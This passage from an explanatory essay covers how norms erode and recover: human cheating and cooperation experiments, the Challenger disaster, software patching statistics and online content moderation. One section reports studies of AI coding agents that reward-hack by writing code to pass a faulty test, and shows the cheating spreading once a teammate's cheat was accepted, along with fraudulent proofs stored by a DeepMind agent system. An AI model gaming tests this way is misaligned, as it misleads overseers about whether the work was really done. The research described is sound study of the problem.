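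A follow-up study suggests that the same information can also repair a norm. In *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, Rauhut (2013) had 240 people roll the die twelve times in each of four rounds, and asked many of them to guess what the others had reported. Learning what the others had reported had little effect on average. But among people who had underestimated the others' lying, 25.6% of those who received the information lied, compared with 12.7% of those who didn't. Among people who had overestimated it, 21.8% lied with the information, compared with 56.3% without it.

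The information may not explain all of these differences. Rauhut sorted people by their guesses in each round, and feedback from earlier rounds could already have changed those guesses, so the people he compared may have differed in other ways. But if the result holds, a company whose staff wrongly believe that everyone skips safety tests could strengthen the rule by publishing the true figure. Publishing it could weaken the rule if staff wrongly believe that almost nobody skips them.

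### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, studied how a minority can change everyone else's behavior. They recruited 194 people for ten online groups. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name.

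In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other members switched to the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra person in the minority was enough to change the outcome.

This happens because people choose the name that would have worked best in their recent encounters, and they seemed to remember about twelve. Suppose someone switches after meeting the new name in at least 7 of their last 12 encounters. The chance of this is about 0.07% if 15% of people use the new name, and 1.4%, or 20 times as high, if 25% do. Each person who switches also makes others more likely to switch.

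The groups with small minorities recovered from violations. Members switched to the new name now and then, but they eventually went back to the old one even though the minority never gave up. Larger minorities pushed their groups past a tipping point like those in ecosystems. The new name would probably have survived even if the minority had then left, because everyone now had a reason to use it, but the researchers did not test this.

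Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere. In their model, it is lower when people have shorter memories and slightly higher when they are attached to the old convention. Also, unlike with a name, people can gain by breaking a safety rule alone. Someone who skips a test saves time whatever colleagues do, so a smaller minority might be enough to overturn the rule.

### Cooperation with and without punishment

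Economists study rules of this kind with a game in which everyone benefits if all contribute, but each person does better by keeping their own money. In the version described in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the person who contributed it.

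In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions to a shared fund fell to a low level over ten rounds without punishment. When players were then allowed to pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions jumped in the next round. In groups that kept the same members, they went on rising until most people gave everything. Players punished low contributors even though they gained nothing by doing so, and they punished more heavily the further a contribution fell below the group's standard.

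The clearest experimental case of a norm recovering is Fehr and Gächter's public goods game. Contributions declined when players couldn't punish each other, then rose faster than they had fallen once punishment was allowed. They recovered because the rules changed and everyone knew it. When Fehr and Gächter ran the game in the opposite order, contributions dropped after punishment ended, so cooperation seems to have depended on the continuing threat.

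Cooperation can fade without any obvious violation. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who are willing to contribute, but somewhat less than others do. If nobody sets out to exploit the group but everyone gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall below half their starting level after seven rounds.

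### A norm that recovered too late

None of these experiments varied the time between violations. A survey in Rome gives some evidence of how fast a norm recovers outside the laboratory. Vriens and colleagues surveyed 1,977 people about social distancing in ten waves between June 2021 and February 2022, with a new sample of residents in each wave. Respondents estimated how far apart others stood in supermarket queues. The official rule throughout was to stay at least 1 metre apart.

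Over the summer, weekly COVID-19 deaths in the region fell from 74 to 7, and the distance that people expected others to keep fell from 103 cm to 95 cm. By mid-October, weekly deaths were back up to 25, but the expected distance continued to fall, to 92 cm in mid-November. It then rose slightly but was still below 1 metre in early February, when weekly deaths reached 123. After allowing for the number of deaths, Vriens and colleagues found that the expected distance was about 7 cm lower in the second half of the study than in the first.

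The distance people thought others approved of hardly changed, and stayed above 1 metre throughout. Residents apparently believed that most people still supported a rule that many no longer followed. Expectations about enforcement weakened more. In June, people expected others to object to anyone closer than 91 cm. That distance fell to about 80 cm by August, recovered to 85 cm by January, then fell back to 80 cm.

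In these figures, the norm took months to recover and was near its weakest when people needed it again. The figures don't isolate the effect of violations, because the norm first weakened as the danger receded. Vaccination may also have given people good reason to stand closer together in the second winter than they did in June.

### When nobody tries to recover

People can restore a norm only if they notice that it has weakened. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined a case in which engineers did not notice. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped from a booster rocket joint that rubber rings should have sealed. The rings were not supposed to suffer any damage, but engineers had found some after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981. They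 investigated and decided the joint still had a sufficient safety margin, and flights continued. When they found worse damage after later flights, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. She argues that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before. Suppose a team accepts any result up to 10% worse than the worst it has accepted so far. No single decision stands out, but after eight steps of 10% the team accepts more than twice the original damage.

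More time between incidents doesn't help here, because nobody sees anything to recover from, and it can even do harm. A filter recovers during a quiet month, but NASA took every safe return as further evidence that the damage was tolerable. A team can guard against this by comparing each result with the original written standard instead of with the last result it accepted.

### Condemnation as repair

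A violation can also leave a norm stronger than before. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in the 1890s that punishing crime matters mainly for its effect on law-abiding people, who reaffirm their shared rules by condemning the offender. On this view, most of the damage comes from failing to respond to a violation, and a prompt response can more than make up for the violation.

*The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2013) provides some experimental support. On a clean street in Groningen, 40% of passers-by helped a stranger who had dropped some oranges. Of those who had just seen someone drop a can and pick it up again, 64% helped, as did 82% of those who had just passed someone sweeping up other people's litter. Seeing order restored had a stronger effect than seeing a street that was already clean. Each condition had only 50 to 61 people. The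 sweeper was about 20 metres from the oranges, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted until the following day.

Good examples may also spread less easily than bad ones. Dimant (2018) found that feeling close to others makes people's antisocial behaviour more contagious, and does so more than for prosocial behaviour. A close-knit team might therefore lose a norm faster than it could rebuild it.

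The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that the effect of a dispute over an international norm depends on what the parties disagree about. A government that denies that its interrogations amount to torture still accepts the ban, and the argument may clarify what the ban covers. A government that defends torture as legitimate attacks the ban itself, which is more likely to weaken it. Similarly, a manager who claims that a small update didn't need safety tests does less harm to the testing rule than one who calls the tests a waste of time.

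A strong norm can make people less willing to condemn violations. Vriens and colleagues asked participants whether they would tell someone who stood too close to step back. Of those who normally would, 39% said they would stop objecting if they knew that most people kept their distance. Some thought a single exception didn't matter, and many participants feared an aggressive reaction. Of those who normally wouldn't object, 27% said they would start. Overall, knowing that most people kept their distance made participants 18 percentage points less likely to object, while knowing that most others would object made them 5 points more likely to. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that an organisation should publicise that its members challenge violations, not only that violations are rare.

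### Cheating among AI agents

With AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, researchers can repeat such experiments thousands of times. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Cheating meant writing code just to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

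In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. The figures below are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
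| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |

Most of the rise in cheating came from the first accepted cheat, which left few agents following the norm by the time a second violation occurred. In one experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96%, and two more raised it to 100%. For an older model, gpt-4.1, the share went from 9% to 86% and then to 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, as all 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

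Rejecting cheats gave only weak protection against further cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, probably because the record still showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Cheating therefore spread partly because agents learned a technique, so the comparison with human norms only partly fits. Approval also matters, since agents copied the same code far more often when it was labeled "accepted".

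Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. In teams whose record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that teams be warned before then.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which agents saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

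The experiments contain one hint about recovery. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem and an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the memory of the violation.

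Developers can therefore replace every agent on a team with one that has never seen the rule broken, which no human organisation can do. This resembles the proactive recovery of computers from a clean copy, but it works only if the shared record is also clean. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a system that automatically stored every accepted mathematical proof in a common library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. A fresh agent would have found them too. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. An accepted cheat could also outlast every agent that saw it if it ended up in the next model's training data, and Vaid regards the effect of that as an open problem.

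## Are software flaws exploited faster than they are patched?

Attackers never exploit most software flaws. For the few they do exploit, the first attack often comes before most organisations have installed the patch, and sometimes before the patch exists. Each newly exploited flaw is a shock to the staff who maintain an organisation's computers, and they have recovered once they fix the last affected machine.

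### The life of a flaw

After someone finds a flaw, the vendor writes a patch and usually releases it at about the same time as the flaw becomes public. The flaw gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international list. Organisations then install the patch, machine by machine. Attackers can exploit the flaw at any point after one of them learns of it. If they start before the vendor knows about it, the flaw is a *zero-day*. A public flaw that already has a patch is an *n-day*.

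The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that it has confirmed were used in attacks, and each listing is a public warning to patch. Published statistics measure the time between different pairs of dates, so they can differ widely without contradicting one another.

| What the statistic measures | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's repair time | The organisation detects the flaw | It has fixed every affected machine |
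| A machine's repair time | A scan first finds the flaw on that machine | Someone fixes that machine |
| Response to a warning | CISA lists the flaw | Someone fixes the machine |
| Time to exploit | The vendor releases a patch | The first known attack |
| Time from publication to exploitation | The flaw's CVE record appears | The first evidence of an attack |

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a security company's analysis of more than a billion repair records, shows how much measured exposure depends on the starting date. Attack code for a flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, circulated for 110 days before the flaw became public. Organisations then took 137 days on average to fix it. A team that counts from publication would record 137 days of exposure instead of the true 247.

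### Slower repairs

Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes the best-known figures on patching in its *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition covers the year to October 2025 and examines how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in CISA's catalogue. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) quotes its main findings.

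| | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Catalogued flaws the median organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

A flaw counts as fully repaired only when every affected machine is fixed. If an organisation fixes 399 machines in a week and the 400th after 43 days, its repair time is 43 days. Organisations never finished most repairs, and the median presumably covers only those they did finish, so the typical flaw stays open somewhere in the organisation for longer than 43 days.

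Exploited flaws began 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 20% a year earlier. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), they overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Exploits have been the most common way in for six years running in Mandiant's investigations, which cover a different set of victims, so the change may be less sudden than Verizon's ranking suggests.

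Verizon's data predate the strongest AI models of 2026. Its researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to organisations falling behind on patching than to attackers using AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

### How average repair times mislead

Qualys, which supplied Verizon with repair records, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case in its own analysis. By that measure, the median repair took 9 days in both years, and the mean fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. Repairs seem to have become faster on average, but 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before.

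The mean improved because it leaves out unfinished repairs. Suppose a team fixes 90 machines in 10 days each and another 10 in 200 days each. The mean is 29 days. If someone calculates it after 100 days, only the quick repairs count and the mean is 10 days. It would also be 10 days if the team gave up on the other 10 machines.

By the end of Qualys's observation period, organisations had closed 96.4% of the previous year's cases but only 91.1% of the latest year's. The apparent improvement in the mean disappears if the cases still open take more than about 176 days on average to close. That seems likely, since 9% of the latest year's cases were still open about a year after CISA listed the flaws.

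A few very long repairs can also raise the mean far above the median. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in software for building web applications, the median repair time was 49 days and the mean was 266 days. The median better describes the repair time of a typical machine, but it would stay at 49 days even if nobody ever fixed the slowest half of the machines.

The mean is more useful for estimating total exposure, which is the number of machines multiplied by the average time each one stays vulnerable. Qualys estimates that Follina, a flaw that attackers could trigger with a Word document, exposed the average affected organisation to about 33,000 machine-days of risk. About 12,000 of these came before the flaw was public and 6,200 in the next 23 days. The other 14,600 came after that, when the organisation had fixed more than half of its 400 vulnerable machines.

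Unfinished repairs are less of a problem for a *survival curve*, which shows the share of cases still open after a given number of days. Statisticians calculate it one period at a time, using only the cases they can still observe. Suppose a team fixes 60 of 100 machines in the first month. Observation then ends for 20 of the remaining 40, and the team fixes half of the other 20 in the second month. The estimated share still open after two months is 40% × 50%, or 20%.

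| Days after CISA's listing | Open, 2022 | Open, 2023 | Open, 2024 | Open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| **Total cases** | **68.7 million** | **120.8 million** | **295.8 million** | **527.3 million** |

These figures are from Qualys and cover years ending in October. The 2022 column is hard to compare with the others because CISA had just started its catalogue. The percentages in the last row may look slightly too good because Qualys had less time to observe flaws that CISA listed late in a year.

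Repair slows sharply as only the difficult cases remain. The open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364. If organisations had kept up the pace of the first four weeks of 2025, almost no cases would have been open after a year. Pimm's model of proportional recovery would therefore be far too optimistic here.

### Does a heavier load explain the slowdown?

Verizon's figures are what one would expect if organisations could fully fix only a set number of flaws a year and the rest added to a backlog. The typical organisation seems to have fully fixed about four flaws in each year (38% of 11, then 26% of 16), although it had five more to deal with in the second. This calculation is rough, because the percentages describe all the organisations together, while the counts of 11 and 16 describe the median one.

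Organisations' capacity to close cases looks much less fixed in the machine-by-machine data. The number of cases they closed rose by 68% from 2024 to 2025, almost as much as the 78% rise in total cases. Since 2022, both have grown nearly eightfold. Some of this growth comes from Qualys covering more organisations, but Qualys says that the number it covers grew only modestly.

Qualys's main evidence that manual patching has reached a "human ceiling" does not show such a limit. About 60% of cases were still open a week after detection in each of the four years, despite heavy spending on better tools. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) relates this to Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching. But the load grew nearly eightfold, so teams that closed a steady 40% in the first week were making about eight times as many repairs, whereas teams already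 at their limit would have closed a shrinking share.

Both sets of figures can be right if some repairs are easier to automate than others. Laptops and office computers can update themselves, and their median repair times in Qualys' data are consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million cases. Servers and network equipment often need someone to arrange downtime and install the patch by hand. The median repair time was 125 days for a flaw in the WebLogic application server and 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs routers and switches. An organisation could therefore patch most of its machines on time while completely fixing fewer flaws.

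Part of the 2025 setback may also come from faster warnings, which make the response to them look slower even if nobody patches any later. A week after detection, the share of open cases was only 2 percentage points higher than in 2024, but a week after CISA's listing it was 8 points higher. Organisations had fixed 12.1% of cases before the listing, compared with 16.6% the year before. They have less time to patch before the listing if CISA lists flaws sooner, and Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the median time to listing at 5 days, down from 8.5.

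Companies that sell security products also disagree about the cause, and each prefers an explanation that suits its products. Qualys blames a lack of capacity and recommends the kind of automated patching it sells. Dataminr, which sells threat alerts, blames poor prioritisation in *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Is Really Telling CISOs*. Tenable warns of "systemic failure" in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) and recommends its own platform. Both Qualys and Tenable contributed data to Verizon's report.

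The non-profit Center for Internet Security, which has less to gain from alarming figures, also sees reports of flaws rising while the capacity to repair them stagnates. However, its paper *Security Stagflation* mistakenly calls Verizon's median a mean, which shows how easily these statistics are confused.

A heavier load is therefore a plausible reason for the slower full repairs, but two years of totals aren't enough to establish this. The flaws of 2025 may instead have affected more equipment that is hard to patch. A better test would compare organisations whose load rose a lot with similar ones whose load barely changed.

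### Attacks that come before the patch

The mean time to exploit a software flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) to −1 day in 2024 (Qualys) and −7 days in Mandiant's latest data (Kutscher). The time is measured from the release of the vendor's patch, so it is negative for any attack that comes before the patch.

The mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean is −7 days, although defenders had 5 days to patch nine of the ten. The mean also leaves out every flaw that attackers never used, so it doesn't predict how long a newly published flaw will go unexploited.

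The security firm VulnCheck measures time to exploitation from the publication of a flaw's CVE record and gets very different results. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had used 23% of newly exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120. This measure includes old flaws that attackers start exploiting years later, and because it is a median, a few very early attacks have little effect on it.

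Faster patching doesn't help against a zero-day until a patch exists, so until then defenders can only limit the damage, for instance by disconnecting the vulnerable machine from the internet. Speed matters a great deal for n-days, which now seem to be the larger part of the growing problem. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the Google Threat Intelligence Group's finding that rapid attacks on selected high-risk flaws, rather than a flood of zero-days, drove the rise in exploitation in 2026. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which reveals what the patch fixed.

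In one such case, an AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven days. An organisation that took Qualys' median of nine days to patch the flaw would have been vulnerable to all six groups.

The first attacks on a flaw usually target only some of the organisations that have it. At least two groups used ToolShell, an attack on Microsoft's SharePoint servers, before a patch existed, and three more began after Microsoft had released one. The first attackers to use Follina chose their targets carefully, and ordinary criminals adopted it later. An organisation that patches after 20 days is too late to stop the first attackers, but it is protected against those who would have reached it on day 60.

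For this reason, comparing the first attack with the average repair makes defenders look worse than they are. Qualys made that comparison for 52 well-documented flaws and found that repair was slower for 88% of them. Attackers had used half of the 52 before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure, so defenders had time to act before the first attack on only 23. The average repair came before the first attack for about six of these. Qualys concedes that the sample may lean towards high-profile flaws, and a few very long repairs inflate the averages.

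Some of the other defeats were avoidable. The first attack on the WebLogic flaw came 71 days after disclosure, but the median repair took 125 days.

### The surge of 2026

Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts exceed the revised full-year forecast of about 66,000 that APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported in July.

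The number of flaws fixed in Microsoft's monthly patch releases grew even faster, from about 100 a month before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (The Stack, 2026) reports that by September the company had issued more patches in 2026 than in the previous two years combined.

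Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. This explains part of the increase, because more flaws get into the official count.

Finding a flaw has become much easier than fixing it. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to search widely used software for flaws. The project had reported more than 23,000 findings by midyear, but only 126 had become published CVEs by Garrity's count. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

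The gap exists partly because many of the reports are recent. It also concerns an earlier stage than Verizon's figures, since maintainers must write a patch before users can install it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and the number of reports has overwhelmed some of them. The Center for Internet Security says that too many reports led the widely used tool cURL to close its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

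An unpatched flaw that only its finder and the maintainer know about is less dangerous than a public one. That lasts only until someone else finds it, and attackers can search the same code with similar AI models.

Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research unit of the network company Cisco, expect the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through the existing stock of old code. Maintainers and patching teams would then face a very large but temporary burst of work. Qualys predicts that the volume will not level off. Both Cisco and Qualys sell products that help customers cope with unpatched flaws, and Talos recommends two of Cisco's in the post that contains its forecast.

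### Choosing what to patch first

The main argument against the claim that defenders have lost is that attackers use only a small share of flaws. When Microsoft's October release appeared, attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 flaws in it. Talos found that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Garrity found that published flaws rose by 45% and newly exploited ones by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

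VulnCheck estimates that about 1.4% of software flaws are exploited. It divides the number of flaws, of any age, that attackers started using in a period by the number published in that period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has since fallen, because the number of flaws published has grown faster than the number newly exploited.

The number of exploited flaws can rise even if their share stays the same. Cornelißen reports that the share was still about 1.4% in November. If VulnCheck calculated this figure in the same way for the year so far, attackers had started using about 1,400 flaws, compared with 884 in the whole of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). However, the November figure may just repeat the one for the first half of the year, when the count was 495.

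The ratio is also uncertain because attackers often start exploiting a flaw long after its publication, so it is too early to know how many of the flaws published in 2026 they will exploit. Zero Day Clock does not calculate the ratio, because making CVE numbers easier to obtain raises the count of published flaws but not the count of exploited ones.

Early attacks are a better guide to how much time defenders have. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, about the same as in VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025. Google, however, counted 141 flaws that became public and were attacked in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is two-thirds more per month, though the number of flaws published each month doubled between January and August.

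Flaws that AI finds don't seem to attract more attacks than others so far. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 such flaws that Garrity traced. These flaws could still prove more dangerous over time. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's data let an attacker run their own code remotely on the victim's machine.

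Since attackers use so few flaws, choosing well which to patch first can help more than a large increase in the number an organisation can patch. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and it can fix 100 in time. Picking at random would fix one or two of the 14, while working from a list of 100 that includes 10 of them would remove most of the danger with the same amount of work.

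Severity scores alone don't show which flaws to patch first. Microsoft rated 85 of the October flaws as critical, far more than attackers were using. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering evidence of attacks, how exposed the affected machine is and what its loss would cost the business. A CISA directive similarly considers whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them and whether the machine is open to the internet. It calls for a patch within three days in the worst cases.

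Evidence of attacks is often late or missing. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to see what attackers try, and in the first half of 2026 it saw them use 61 newly exploited flaws. CISA's catalogue included only 12 of these. Organisations that wait for the catalogue will get no warning of some attacks, and a warning from any list will come too late for flaws that attackers use before publication.

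Verizon's results also show the limits of prioritisation. The median organisation had to fix 16 of the flaws that CISA had selected because attackers were using them. Even with such a short list, organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of these flaws. Better selection could reduce 100,000 flaws to a manageable number, but it would not provide the downtime or staff to patch the last few servers.

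For machines that can't get a patch quickly, Qualys recommends blocking the traffic an attack needs or isolating the machine until someone can install the patch. This shortens the exposure but not the repair time, so the improvement would not show up in the repair times above. It also reduces the pressure to rush out a patch that might cause a failure.

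## Can banned content be removed faster than it returns?

Removing a harmful post prevents only the harm it would have done later. Removal after a day achieves little if most of the audience saw the post in the first hour, but a lot if it would have circulated for months. Banned content also comes back, as copies of the same video or as new accounts run by the same people, so platforms often have to remove it repeatedly.

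### What removal within a day prevents

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model posts that trigger further posts, such as a false claim that other people repeat. Suppose each harmful post directly triggers *n* others on average over its lifetime. Those trigger more in turn, so if *n* is below 1, one post eventually leads to

1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*)

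posts, including itself. If the platform removes every harmful post after a delay Δ, each one triggers only *m* others before it disappears, and the total falls to 1/(1 − *m*). The share of harm prevented is therefore

1 − (1 − *n*)/(1 − *m*).

How close *m* gets to *n* depends on the post's *half-life*, the time it takes to trigger half of its direct follow-ups. In the model, follow-ups arrive quickly at first and then tail off very slowly:

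*m* = *n*·(1 − (*c*/(*c* + Δ))^θ)

Here *c* is 30 seconds, roughly how long people wait before they react, and θ sets how fast they lose interest. The half-life is *c*·(2^(1/θ) − 1).

Schneider and Rizoiu applied this to tweets from the second half of 2022. For the hashtag #climatescam, *n* was typically 0.75 and the half-life 7.5 minutes, which makes θ about 0.25. Without removal, one harmful post leads to 4 in total. After 24 hours, 86% of its direct follow-ups have appeared, so removing it then gives an *m* of 0.65 and a total of 2.8. Removal after a day prevents 29% of the harm, and removal after an hour would prevent 47%.

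For #americafirst, *n* was only 0.44 and the half-life was 14 minutes. The longer half-life gives the platform more time, but removal within 24 hours still prevents just 13% of the harm because each follow-up the platform stops would have triggered fewer others. To prevent 20%, it would have to act within 2.2 hours.

Other platforms are slower than Twitter. The table uses half-lives that Schneider and Rizoiu quote and applies their formula with *n* = 0.75 throughout. Even instant removal would prevent only 75% of the harm, because the original post counts too.

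| Platform | Half-life of a post | Harm prevented by removal after 24 hours | Harm prevented by removal after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 42% | 56% |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 52% | 62% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 60% | 66% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 64% | 68% |

The figures for slow removal depend on the model's long tail of late follow-ups. If interest in a Twitter post kept halving every 24 minutes, removing it after a day would prevent almost nothing. Data from Facebook suggest that the tail is shorter than the formula implies. By the formula, 35% of a Facebook post's direct follow-ups come more than 30 hours after posting. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), which covers more than 2 million posts from US news sources, found that only 10% of engagement came that late. Engagement includes likes as well as new posts, so the two figures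 aren't quite comparable, but the table probably overstates how much slow removal prevents.

The same study estimated that Facebook's removals in an ordinary period prevented 21% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have received. Nearly a week after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook began removing older posts as well, but those removals prevented less than 1%. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) similarly found in simulations that removing illegal content within hours reduced exposure to it, but removing it later did not.

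Schneider and Rizoiu are more hopeful. They recommend that moderators start with posts whose *n* is above 0.8, where even slow removal can prevent more than half of the harm. They also think the large platforms have enough staff. By their figures, each moderator handles 600 to 800 reports a day, which leaves less than a minute per report in an eight-hour shift.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), Facebook's own account of its response, reports that fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, when it had about 4,000 views. By then, someone on the forum 8chan had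 posted a link to a copy on another site.

Over the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, or 17 a second. It stopped more than 1.2 million of them, about 80%, at upload by using *hashes*, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise copies of a known video. It removed the other 300,000 or so only after someone had posted them, according to the company, as quoted in Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*. These figures exclude copies that Facebook never found, so the true share stopped at upload was lower.

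The original had so few views and so many copies that most uploaders had probably found the video elsewhere. Once the first copy was out, taking the original down a few minutes sooner would have made little difference. Hashes helped more because they made Facebook resistant to every copy it could recognise. Altered versions, such as screen recordings, were harder to match, so Facebook added audio matching to catch them. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through a database run by an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Each new version was a new shock, but 800 versions are far easier to deal with than 1.5 million uploads.

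Two months later, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to keep such videos from spreading. GIFCT adopted a crisis protocol for livestreamed attacks, under which members quickly share hashes of the footage. They first used it in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

Sites can now detect banned content much faster than before, but people can copy it even faster. When a gunman livestreamed a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming site Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on another site drew more than 3 million views.

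### The one-hour rule

The EU has set a legal limit on recovery time for terrorist content. Since June 2022, national authorities have been able to order a platform to remove such material throughout the EU within one hour of receiving the order, according to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).

An hour is 2.5 half-lives for a post on Twitter, and it starts only after someone has found the post and an authority has assessed it and issued the order. Except in emergencies, an authority must also give a platform 12 hours' notice before sending its first order. The full delay can therefore be closer to the 24 hours in Schneider and Rizoiu's model than to one hour.

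According to Pingen's *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (2024), authorities had issued only about 350 removal orders by the end of 2023. That is about 19 a month across the EU, so the rule can't have directly reduced the total amount of terrorist content by much. The count doesn't show how many orders platforms obeyed in time. The European Commission scheduled an evaluation of the regulation for 2026.

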